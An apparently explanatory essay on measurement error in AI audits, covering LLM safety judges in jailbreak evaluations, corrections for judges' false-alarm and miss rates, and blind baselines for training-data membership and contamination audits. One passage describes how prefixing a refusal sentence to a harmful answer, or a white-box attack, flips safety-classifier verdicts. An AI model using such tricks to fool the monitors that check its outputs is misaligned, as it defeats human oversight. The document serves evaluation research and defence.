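| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −15 | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 | 71% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −16 | 70% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 | 62% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 | 62% |

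GPT-4 Turbo almost always preferred the apologetic copy of two otherwise identical answers. (The paper's abstract gives the largest effect as 98%, and its table gives 97%.) This test probably exaggerates the problem, since the apology was the only difference a judge could use to choose. The 15-point effect between two real chatbots is more worrying, because a developer could gain that much by teaching a chatbot to apologise more, without changing what it tells people.

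The other artefacts mattered less. Verbosity and the closing offer each changed judges' win rates by no more than about two points. The invented source tended to lower an answer's win rate, by up to eight points, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant do not determine why.

Agreement with humans poorly predicted which judges would resist artefacts. The apology barely affected Command R Plus, yet that model tied for the lowest agreement with humans among the eleven judges. Both researchers worked at Cohere, which makes the Command models, so an outside replication of that result would be useful. All eleven judges date from 2023 or 2024, so their individual scores are weak evidence about current models.

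Rerunning the judge wouldn't expose the artefact. At temperature zero, which should make a model's output repeatable, 0% to 5.7% of a judge's votes changed from one run to the next, and overall win rates moved by at most 0.6 points. Mistral 8x7B gave the same votes each time and still preferred the apologetic copy by a net 40%.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried three juries of models, which decide by majority vote. The best combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because the last two had opposite position biases. It was much less sensitive to artefacts than most single judges, but apologies and position still affected it. The researchers chose its members using results from the same tests, so it might do worse on new data. All three juries agreed with humans 70% or 71% of the time, about as often as the best single judge.

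These judges compared pairs of answers, whereas the judge in the running case labels one answer at a time. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* tests judges that work this way. The researcher took harmful answers that each judge had correctly flagged and added a sentence of refusal at the start, leaving the harmful text unchanged. This reversed between 39% and 88% of the verdicts from the three general-purpose models, although two of those rates rest on only 16 and 47 answers. It reversed just 0.4% of the HarmBench classifier's verdicts, but an attack that used access to the classifier's weights reversed 21 of 30.

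The same classifier did very badly in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so being able to resist a refusal sentence evidently doesn't protect it against other changes in the text.

### Answers produced under attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four open-weight models, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set. It used five methods. The simplest sent the request unchanged, many times. The others disguised or reworded it, and some used a judge's scores to guide the search for a version that worked. The researchers rated 2,370 answers themselves, and annotators hired through the company Labelbox rated another 4,272, on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 and above counted as harmful.

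They compared these labels with four judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. For the main comparison they used 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, balanced across models and attacks. Accuracy varied with three kinds of shift:

- **Attack:** some attacks produce garbled or unusual text, unlike the harmful answers in a validation set.
- **Model:** each model has its own style, and the smaller models' answers were slightly harder to judge.
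- **Topic:** subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

These shifts interact, so an auditor can't measure the effect of an attack on one chatbot and assume it will be the same on another. Undisguised requests were among the hardest cases when the answers came from Llama-3.1-8B, but considerably easier when they came from the larger Gemma model.

Moving the judge's threshold would not have helped much, because the scores of harmful and harmless answers overlapped too heavily for any threshold to separate them. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. The AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful answer above a randomly chosen harmless one, so random scoring would give 0.5.

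The judges could also agree and still be wrong. On several of the 100 requests, all four gave nearly unanimous labels that were mostly incorrect. The researchers also measured each judge's accuracy on the answers that the other three had all mislabelled. For three of the judges, accuracy fell from 51–59% overall to 17–30% on these answers. Accuracy would not have dropped like this if the judges' mistakes were unrelated. A shared artefact could explain the drop, but so could errors in the human labels, because a wrong label makes every correct judge look mistaken.

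The paper's title claims more than the data can support. People labelled only answers that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, so the sample leaves out nearly all the plain refusals, which most judges get right. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 answers, of which 9,500 are obvious refusals and 500 look suspicious. A judge that marks all the refusals as harmless and guesses at random on the rest is right 97.5% of the time overall. Its flags would still be unreliable, because they would all come from the 500 answers where it is guessing.

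The same selection means the study can't measure how much harm the judges miss across a whole audit. If StrongREJECT passed a harmful answer, no person looked at it.

The paper is also inconsistent in places. It gives the number of labelled answers as both 6,642 and 6,442, but the two batches add up to 6,642. It says that 1,437 answers (78%) were harmful and 5,205 (22%) harmless, but the percentages are swapped. The counts must be right, because the paper also says that each step up the scale had fewer answers, so the three harmful levels can't hold more than 60% of the total. About 22% of the answers that StrongREJECT flagged were therefore harmful by human standards, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the two groups as relatively balanced.

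A third contradiction is harder to resolve. Average accuracy rose to 70% when the researchers selected the 41 requests whose answers were easiest to judge, but the accuracy before that selection is 57% in the text and 53% in a figure caption.

### When any flag counts as a success

Jailbreak tests often send the same request many times and count the attack as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n answers is

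1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a judge has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false success is 9.6% for ten answers and 63% for 100. The judge in the running case has a false-alarm rate of 5%, which raises the chance to 99.4% for 100 answers. With 100 answers per request, that judge would mark a chatbot that never said anything harmful as failing almost every request.

Real errors are not independent. A judge that reacts to the word "bomb" will flag many answers to one request and none to another, so the true figure is probably lower than the formula suggests. But one of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. Attacks that use a judge's score to choose the next attempt can also find harmless text that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. Human ratings of the answers changed little as these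 searches went on.

The effect on published results can be large. When the researchers multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the attack that relied on heavy sampling went from the highest success rate to the lowest in one comparison.

They recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are genuine and the flags are independent, the chance that the attack really worked is 22% with one flag, 71% with five and 92% with ten. However, this calculation assumes that some flags are genuine. If a chatbot never gave harmful answers, an auditor who kept sampling would eventually collect ten false flags, so someone has to read the flagged answers.

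### Correcting the reported rate

An auditor who knows a judge's error rates can work backwards from the reported rate to the true one. Write p for the reported rate and θ for the true rate. Collecting the terms that contain θ in the equation from the running case gives

p = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

θ = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

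Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to language-model judges. In the running case, it gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 ÷ 0.85 = 1%, the true rate.

Multiplying the flagged rate by the judge's precision is simpler but less reliable, because it ignores harmful answers the judge missed and because precision changes with the base rate. The judge in the running example would have a precision of 94% on a validation set that was 45% harmful. Applying that figure to the audit would reduce the flagged rate only from 5.85% to 5.5%. The shortcut is reasonable when people have measured precision on flagged answers from the audit itself, as they did in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

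The full correction works even if harmful answers are much rarer in the audit than in the labelled set, but it requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both. Suppose the true rate is still 1%, but the judge's specificity, which was 95% on the validation set, is 90% on the chatbot's answers. The reported rate is then 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 10.8%. The auditor, still using 95%, calculates (0.108 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 6.8%. This corrected figure looks plausible but is nearly seven times the true rate.

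An error in the other direction is easier to notice. If specificity on the chatbot's answers were 97%, the reported rate would be 3.9% and the correction would give −1.3%.

A real benchmark contains a mismatch of this kind. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) checked their panel of language-model judges against 859 human-labelled answers. The panel missed 16.4% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. With those error rates, it should flag at least 37.9% of answers from any system, however safe. In the benchmark, it flagged 18.65% of answers given under attack and 11.08% of those given without one. Putting the 18.65% into the formula gives a true rate of −42%, which is impossible.

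The error rates from the labelled set therefore can't match those in the benchmark, so readers can't use them to correct the published results. The labelled answers came from just 15 requests and may have included fewer plain refusals than the benchmark did, which could explain the difference. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the judges tend to flag safe answers, and they plan to reduce the margin of error in the next version.

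### How many labels a correction needs

People have to label a calibration set before anyone can estimate sensitivity and specificity, and those estimates are uncertain too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

where Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of answers in the audit, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers in the calibration set. Suppose the auditor in the running case has labels for 100 of each. The 95% interval around the corrected rate of 1% is then about 5 points either way, so it can't settle whether the rate is below the developer's 2%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 harmless answers. To bring the interval down to one point either way, the auditor would need around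 3,500 of them.

People would need to read fewer answers if they skipped the judge. By the same kind of approximation, reading about 400 randomly chosen chatbot answers would be enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point. A stricter method for rare events would need about 800, still far fewer than 3,500.

The paper works out when a judge is worth using, assuming it can label unlimited answers for free. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity never beats human labels alone if both are below about 85%. If both are 95%, it gives a more precise estimate only when the true rate is between roughly 6% and 94%. The researchers tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was worth using. GPT-4.1-mini was worth using on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

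Corrected intervals are still much better than uncorrected ones. In the paper's simulations, the 95% intervals around the raw judge scores almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. However, the simulated judge had the same error rates in calibration and in the test, which an auditor can't take for granted.

### Comparing two models

When auditors compare two chatbots, or two versions of one, measuring the judge's error rates once and using them for both can create a false difference in safety. Suppose that both chatbots give harmful answers 1% of the time, but the judge's specificity is 95% for the first and 90% for the second because their writing styles differ. If the auditor uses 95% for both, the corrected rates of harmful answers are 1% for the first and 6.8% for the second.

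Fiedler (2026) studied this problem in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The denominator of the correction is sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The correction divides any error in the assumed specificity by J, so the error is magnified more when the judge is weak. In the running case, where J is 0.85, a 5-point error in specificity shifts the corrected rate by 5.8 points. If J were 0.3, the same error would shift it by 16.5 points.

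Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, using judges to decide whether answers were correct. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw scores from Mistral Large as the judge put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's.

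Checking J for each model would have given a clear warning in biology, but this check doesn't always give one. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

The safer option is to label some answers from each model. Fiedler had the most success with PPI++, which starts from the human labels for a model and uses the judge's scores only to refine the estimate. It gives those scores little weight if the judge is poor. In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler advises researchers to weaken their claims when J is low rather than look for the estimator that gives the most convenient answer.

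Fiedler also sets out what a report based on a judge should include:

- whether the figures are raw or corrected, and by which method
- the size of the calibration set, and whether the models under comparison share it
- confidence intervals, with an explanation of which sources of uncertainty they cover
- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals
- for comparisons, the difference in J between the models

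### Newer judges

Some recent judges make fewer mistakes. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the majority human label on 344 of 375 answers, or 91.7%. It wrongly flagged 8.9% of the harmless answers and missed 7.9% of the harmful ones. People considered 240 answers harmful and the judge flagged 233, so its estimate of the share of harmful answers was only 1.9 percentage points too low.

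That match was close because 64% of the answers were harmful, and with that mix, false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out. With the same error rates in the running case, where 1% of answers are harmful, Claude Sonnet 4.6's estimate would be 9.7%. This is further from the truth than the 5.85% from the judge in the original example, because Claude Sonnet 4.6's specificity is lower.

Other recent judges are more prone to misses than to false alarms. The research organisation FAR.AI publishes a leaderboard of how easily attackers can jailbreak leading models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared the leaderboard's automatic evaluator with human labels on 600 examples. The evaluator agreed with the labels 89.0% of the time. It raised few false alarms but missed 23.6% of the true cases. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of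 the harmful requests in at least one subject area. If the misses are spread evenly and false alarms are negligible, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not be counted as universal. The leaderboard's counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

The high false-alarm rate in Maple and colleagues' benchmark also dates from 2026. A newer judge may well be better, but auditors still have to measure its errors on answers from the chatbot they are auditing.

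### What makes human labels a fit reference

All these error rates are measured against human labels, which are assumed to be correct. In an opinion piece for Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam distinguishes reliability (whether reviewers agree with one another) from validity (whether they are measuring the right thing). Five reviewers who follow the same faulty rule will agree perfectly. Tallam also cites an analysis of 284 papers that evaluated long texts. More than half of the papers did not report whether their reviewers agreed, and fewer than a third explained how they settled disagreements.

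The definition of harm affects the labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives a score of 3 to an answer that includes some relevant information with heavy caveats, and counts it as harmful. Maple and colleagues count an answer as a violation only if it treats the harmful act as acceptable or gives the user practical help, so a cautious answer with general background would pass. A judge that followed one standard perfectly would be marked wrong on some answers under the other, so some of the poor accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* may come from a difference in definitions.

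Reviewers can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. Nine people labelled 40 answers for Maple and colleagues. Their agreement score was 0.88 on whether an answer was a violation, but 0.54 on whether it legitimised the harmful act and 0.63 on whether it gave practical help. Each remaining answer then had just one labeller, so nobody can check agreement on about 95% of the set.

Human reviewers and judges need the same instructions. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked both the same question, but when two answers were equally safe, they encouraged the human reviewers to prefer the better-written or more useful one and told the judges to call a tie. This probably explains some of the disagreement, so the agreement rates of 62% to 71% understate how well the judges recognised safety.

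Surface features can mislead people as well. Two annotators independently read 80 of the altered answers in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* to confirm that they were still harmful. They disagreed on five, and in two of those cases the refusal sentence had misled one annotator. A model's suggestions can also mislead people. Tallam describes an experiment in which crowdworkers who saw a model's label first moved their own labels towards it, which made the model look more accurate. Reviewers should therefore label answers before they see the judge's verdict.

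Small errors in the labels matter most when harm is rare. Suppose reviewers overlook the harm in 1% of the calibration answers they mark as harmless. A perfect judge would flag those answers, and the auditor would count them as false alarms and put the judge's specificity at 99%. If 1% of the chatbot's answers are truly harmful, the judge flags 1%, but the correction reduces the estimate to (0.01 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ 0.99 = 0.

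Rechecking the cases where the judge and the reviewers disagree can catch such mistakes. Timm and colleagues relabelled their disagreements blind, so the reviewers didn't know which label had come from the judge. This method is still biased, because it can only raise the measured agreement. If a refusal sentence fools both the judge and the reviewer, their labels match and nobody rechecks the case. Relabelling a random sample of the matching cases as well would give the auditor a chance of finding these shared errors.

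## Baselines that never see the model: the case of training-data audits

Nobody can tell from reading a text whether it was in a model's training data, though people can judge whether an answer is harmful by reading it. Most developers of leading models don't publish their training data, so auditors try to infer what it contains from the model's responses. A membership audit tests whether a particular text was in the data. A contamination audit tests whether a benchmark's questions were, because a model trained on them may score well from memory. Authors who suspect that a developer trained a model on their books use the same methods.

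Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, defined the basic task as deciding whether a record was in a model's training data, given the record and the ability to query the model. Records in the training data are called members, and the rest are called non-members.

Most methods for language models start from the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens (words or parts of words),

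loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

Training lowers a model's loss on the training texts, so a low loss suggests that a text was in the training data. But simple or repetitive text also has a low loss, even if the model wasn't trained on it. Some methods therefore subtract a second model's loss on the same text, or divide the loss by the text's size after zlib compression. Another method, Min-K%, averages the loss over only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities.

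Researchers usually rate these methods by AUC (the AUROC used above for judges), which here is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, counting ties as half. A stricter measure is the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of members a method flags when its threshold is set to wrongly flag only, say, 5% of non-members. Random guessing at that rate would also flag 5% of members. This measure is more relevant to an accusation of copying, where a false alarm is harmful.

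### A date rule that needs no model

Suppose an auditor wants to test a membership method on a model whose training data ends in December 2022. The auditor takes 1,000 articles from before that cutoff as members and 1,000 from after it as non-members. None of the members mentions a date after the cutoff, but 40% of the non-members do.

Now consider the rule "no later date means member". If the auditor pairs a random member with a random non-member, the non-member mentions a later date 40% of the time and the rule ranks the pair correctly. The other 60% of pairs are ties, so

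AUC = 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.70

The rule never queries the model, so it would score 0.70 even if the developer had trained the model on none of these articles. If a membership method also scores 0.70, the test provides no evidence about the model.

The date rule is a blind baseline, a classifier that uses only the texts. A model-based method can unintentionally rely on the same clue. A model trained on data from before 2023 will be worse at predicting the names and events of 2023, so its loss will be higher on the later articles. The method would then tend to flag any older article as a member, including those the developer never collected.

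The date rule does much worse at a low false-positive rate. It can't distinguish the members from the 600 non-members without a later date, so to flag only 50 non-members (5%) as members, it would have to pick at random one in twelve of all the texts without a later date. That would catch 8.3% of members. A method with an AUC of 0.70 that caught 40% of members at the same false-positive rate would be using something other than this rule, so auditors should compare the method with the rule on both AUC and the share of members caught at a low false-positive rate.

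### The 2024 papers

In 2024, three research groups showed that much of the published evidence for membership methods had this problem. Their experiments used models that are small by current standards, but later work builds on their controls.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five methods on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training data, the Pile, is public and comes with a randomly chosen test set that the developers kept out of training. With non-members from that test set, no method reached an AUC of 0.6, except on code from GitHub. The best result on Wikipedia articles was 0.579. When the researchers replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the members, the same method on the same model scored 0.796.

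Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak results on the random split. Developers usually train a large model on each text only about once, which leaves little trace. Non-members also share a lot of wording with members. On average, over 30% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia test articles also appeared in the training data.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) builds blind baselines for eight published test sets. TPR is the true-positive rate, and FPR is the false-positive rate.

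| Test set | Measure | Best published method | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
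| Gutenberg (books) | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

WikiMIA most closely resembles the worked example. Its members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members come from 2023 or later. A rule that checked whether the latest date in the text was before 2023 caught 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, more than the best published method. A classifier that counted words caught 94.7%.

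Matching the publication dates didn't solve the problem. The Gutenberg set included only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but the non-members had joined the Project Gutenberg website later than the members. By then, the site had changed the links in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html". A blind baseline, which used only the books' text, could exploit such details in the first 1,000 characters of each book. It caught 16.6% of members, slightly fewer than the best published method.

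Some of the other margins are tiny, and most of the blind classifiers had the advantage of learning from labelled members and non-members, which a simple loss threshold doesn't need. The table still shows that these test sets can't distinguish a method that detects training data from one that detects dates or formatting, since even a tie would be enough to show this. It doesn't prove that the published methods used the same clues as the baselines.

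Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) independently reached the same conclusion in *SoK*, a review of the field. Their word-counting classifier scored AUCs from 0.60 to above 0.99 on six test sets that researchers had assembled after the models came out. On random splits of the Pile, it scored between 0.48 and 0.55, about the same as guessing. They then ran eleven membership methods on a random split of the Pile, with a Pythia model of 6.9 billion parameters. The highest AUC was 0.539, even though the papers introducing several of these methods had reported large improvements over earlier ones.

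Meeus and colleagues also found that filtering a random split can make members and non-members distinguishable by their text alone. Duan and colleagues had released a version of their data without the non-members that overlapped most with the training data. The remaining non-members were unusual texts, and in four of six subject areas the word counter could tell them from members with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.86. A milder version of the filter had little effect in most areas, but raised the AUC on GitHub code to 0.68. The best method in the original study had scored 0.69 on GitHub with the largest model, so the study's one apparent success may also have been an artefact.

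### Newer methods and stronger controls

Some later research suggests that membership methods do find a signal, but only a weak one for single texts. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and Shumailov (2025) compared the target model with many reference models that they trained themselves, which takes a lot of compute. The method worked on models of up to a billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue that membership methods still work on language models when auditors test many documents together.

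Pooling documents also makes any difference in dates easier to detect. In the worked example, suppose the auditor tests sets of ten articles and labels a set "member" if none of its articles contains a later date. If the articles are independent, the chance that ten non-members all lack a later date is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. The rule's AUC rises from 0.70 to 0.997, still without using any model. An audit of whole datasets therefore needs a blind baseline that also works on whole datasets.

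Newer test sets try to prevent such differences. *CheckMIABench* (2026) relies on the random order in which developers feed texts to a model during training. It tests a copy of the model saved partway through, with texts from before that point as members and texts from after it as non-members. It also includes several blind baselines as a routine check. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) argues that even random splits match members and non-members only in aggregate, so it matches them more closely on the features that existing methods could exploit. It covers three stages of training and includes a deliberately mismatched version, so that researchers can see how much a method's score depends on the mismatch.

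A different control is to run the whole audit on a "blind" model, one whose training data contained none of the suspect datasets, and count only the target's extra accuracy as evidence. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this for models that make predictions from tables of data. If an audit were 80% accurate on the target and 72% accurate on the blind model, the evidence would be the 8-point gap. This control can catch differences that a word counter would miss, because the blind model processes the texts in much the same way as the target. But the auditor needs a comparable model known not to have seen the data, which is hard to find for text that is widespread on the web.

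### An audit that needs only the next token

Many membership methods need the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, which leading providers increasingly withhold. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, designed a contamination audit that needs only the model's text output. It works as follows:

1. For each document in a dataset, find the three most similar documents in the same dataset and use excerpts from them as context.
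2. Choose up to 16 positions where the wording of the document overlaps most with the context.
3. At each position, give the model the real text up to that point and ask for the next token, once with the context and once without.
4. Count the flips, which are positions where the context makes a wrong answer right (helped) or a right answer wrong (hurt).

The contamination score is

score = hurt ÷ (helped + hurt)

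The idea is that context helps a model predict new text, but helps little with text it has memorised and can even interfere with recall. In one example with a small Pythia model, context helped prediction at 2 positions and hurt it at 11 in a patent from the training data, giving a score of 0.85. In a patent from 2025, context helped at 10 positions and hurt at 1, giving a score of 0.09.

Across 11 open models with known training data, the audit separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.952. It detected 89.3% of the seen datasets at a 5% false-positive rate. Three other methods that use only text output had AUCs between 0.56 and 0.73. On single documents, the audit's AUC was 0.780 and it detected only 17.3% of the seen documents at the same false-positive rate, so its result is poor evidence about any one document.

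The false alarms were also unevenly spread. In a separate check with thresholds set on the other models, the audit wrongly flagged 9 of 179 combinations of model and unseen dataset, or 5%. Six of the nine involved the same set of 2025 patents, so an auditor who used that dataset would have wrongly flagged six of the 11 models.

Most of the unseen datasets were newer than the seen ones, so Lau and colleagues ran a blind baseline, which has no access to the model. It had an AUC of 0.718 and identified none of the seen datasets at a 5% false-positive rate. The audit clearly did better, but it could still have relied on differences in the text that the baseline missed. The researchers therefore took two datasets that a text classifier can separate perfectly, GSM8K (maths problems) and MBPP (programming problems), and varied which of them they used to fine-tune a small Pythia model.

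| Fine-tuned on | Text classifier's AUC | Audit's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K only | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| MBPP only | 1.00 | 0.96 |

When the model had trained on only one of the two datasets, that dataset scored higher, whichever it was. This is much better evidence than the comparison with the blind baseline, because the texts stay the same and only the training changes. But the model went through the data four times, which probably leaves a much stronger trace than ordinary training.

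In a larger experiment, the researchers fine-tuned 14 models for a single pass on randomly chosen sets of documents, and the audit's AUC was 0.858. Counting how often the model got the next token right, without any context, did better, with an AUC of up to 0.935. Lau and colleagues don't claim that their score is better in every setting.

### The runs on Claude and other commercial models

Lau and colleagues also tried the audit on five commercial models, using texts from 2026 as controls that the models had probably not seen. The audit gave no clear result for Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, scored 0.42 on Wikipedia text that it had very likely seen and 0.52 on a 2026 maths competition. The reason may be that capable models predict familiar text well without any context, which leaves few flips to count. The audit could therefore produce a false clean result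 on the texts a model has learned best.

The runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 failed differently. The audit uses a technique called prefill, which places the document's text at the start of the assistant's reply for the model to continue. In a test, open models produced the document's next token at about 73% of positions. Without context, Opus did so at 0.5% of positions and Sonnet at 1.2%. Most of their replies were in the voice of an assistant (92.9% for Opus and 93.8% for Sonnet) instead of continuing the document.

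Assistant-style replies count as wrong answers. In 90% of the flips for Opus and 95% for Sonnet, the wrong answer was a reply of this kind. The score therefore mostly measured whether adding context made the model switch between continuing the document and replying as an assistant.

Lau and colleagues declined to treat any of the Claude scores as evidence of contamination, although some could look alarming. Opus scored 0.95 on medical papers from PubMed Central, but in all 19 of the "hurt" flips there, the model had reformatted the text or replied as an assistant when it had the context. Its score of 1.00 on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, came from three flips in a single document.

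This error was in the model's replies, not in the choice of texts, so a blind baseline could not have caught it. Someone had to read the replies, or at least check how often the model continued the document.

### The limits of a blind baseline

To show that it detects training data, a method must beat a good blind baseline on the same test, but beating the baseline isn't sufficient. In the study by Lau and colleagues, the method based on zlib compression had an AUC of 0.759 on the original datasets, above the blind baseline's 0.718. When the researchers chose the training documents at random, the method's AUC fell to 0.550, barely better than guessing. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the models and datasets were different, but the drop suggests that part of the original score came from differences between the datasets.

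A model may have memorised training data even when an audit method fails to beat the baseline. The word counter used by Meeus and colleagues scored about 0.99 on WikiMIA, which leaves almost no room for any method to do better. Such a test set can't be used to tell whether the model has memorised anything.

A weak baseline can also make a bad test set look sound. LAION-MI, the set of image captions in the table above, was filtered to match members and non-members, keeping only a subset where a classifier trained to tell them apart performed poorly on average. But the non-member captions had been machine-translated into English, and the translation model almost never produced certain characters, such as Cyrillic letters. These characters appeared in well under 1% of the members, too few to affect an average much. By searching for rare strings like these, Das and colleagues caught 8.9% of members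 at a 1% false-positive rate, more than three times as many as the best membership method.

The same thing can happen with arXiv papers from two consecutive months. Meeus and colleagues' word counter had an AUC of only 0.534 on papers from February and March 2023. On a similar collection, Das and colleagues used rare words to catch 2.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly more than the best membership method caught. An auditor should therefore try several baselines, including one that looks for rare features, before concluding that two sets of texts match.

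Splitting texts at random into training and held-out sets avoids most of these problems, provided that any filter applied to the training texts is also applied to the held-out ones. Some held-out texts may still have close copies in the training data. Auditors can use such a split only if the developer made one and published both parts, and auditors of commercial models usually don't have one. A method's success on Pythia doesn't establish how often it would raise false alarms about another model.

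In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) object to using membership methods as proof in copyright lawsuits. The accuser has to show that the result would be unlikely if the developer had not used the text. Measuring that directly would require a version of the model trained without the text, and retraining a large model is too expensive. They recommend other evidence, such as getting the model to reproduce the text, or planting random strings in the text before publishing it.

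An owner who plants strings can generate similar ones, never publish them, and use them for comparison. However, the planted strings may need to be repeated many times to be detected. When Meeus and colleagues tested a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose training data contained such strings, the best-performing method had an AUC of 0.70 for strings that appeared 1,000 times, but only 0.54 for strings that appeared ten times. They also point out that a developer can set aside a random sample of texts before training, even for an expensive model, because this requires no extra training run.

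## Tools that read a model's internals, and tests with scrambled inputs

A blind baseline shows how much of an audit's result remains without the model. Tools that read a model's internals need a similar control because they can produce a convincing result even when the model has learned nothing relevant. The auditor runs the same tool after scrambling something it depends on, such as the tool's training labels or the model's weights.

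Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called an activation. Llama-3-8B, for example, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token at each one. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from these numbers, such as whether the model is lying. A saliency map scores each part of an input, such as each pixel of an image, by how much it seems to matter to the model's output. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry in the dictionary, called a latent, stands for one concept. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

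All of these tools raise the question of whether their output depends on what the model has learned or would be much the same for any model.

### Random labels

A probe has its own training, so high accuracy may only show that the probe has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018 that is now of historical interest, and their probes predicted each word's part of speech from a list of 45 tags. The control has three steps:

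1. Pick a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and use it wherever that word appears. "Dog" might always be an adverb.
2. Train a new probe of the same kind to predict the random tags from the same activations.
3. Test both probes on new sentences and subtract one accuracy from the other.

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
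|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe with 1,000 hidden units did this very well. It could also have reached much of its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags by memorising, since many words nearly always have the same part of speech. The linear probe was almost as accurate on the real tags but much worse at memorising, so its result is better evidence about what ELMo has learned.

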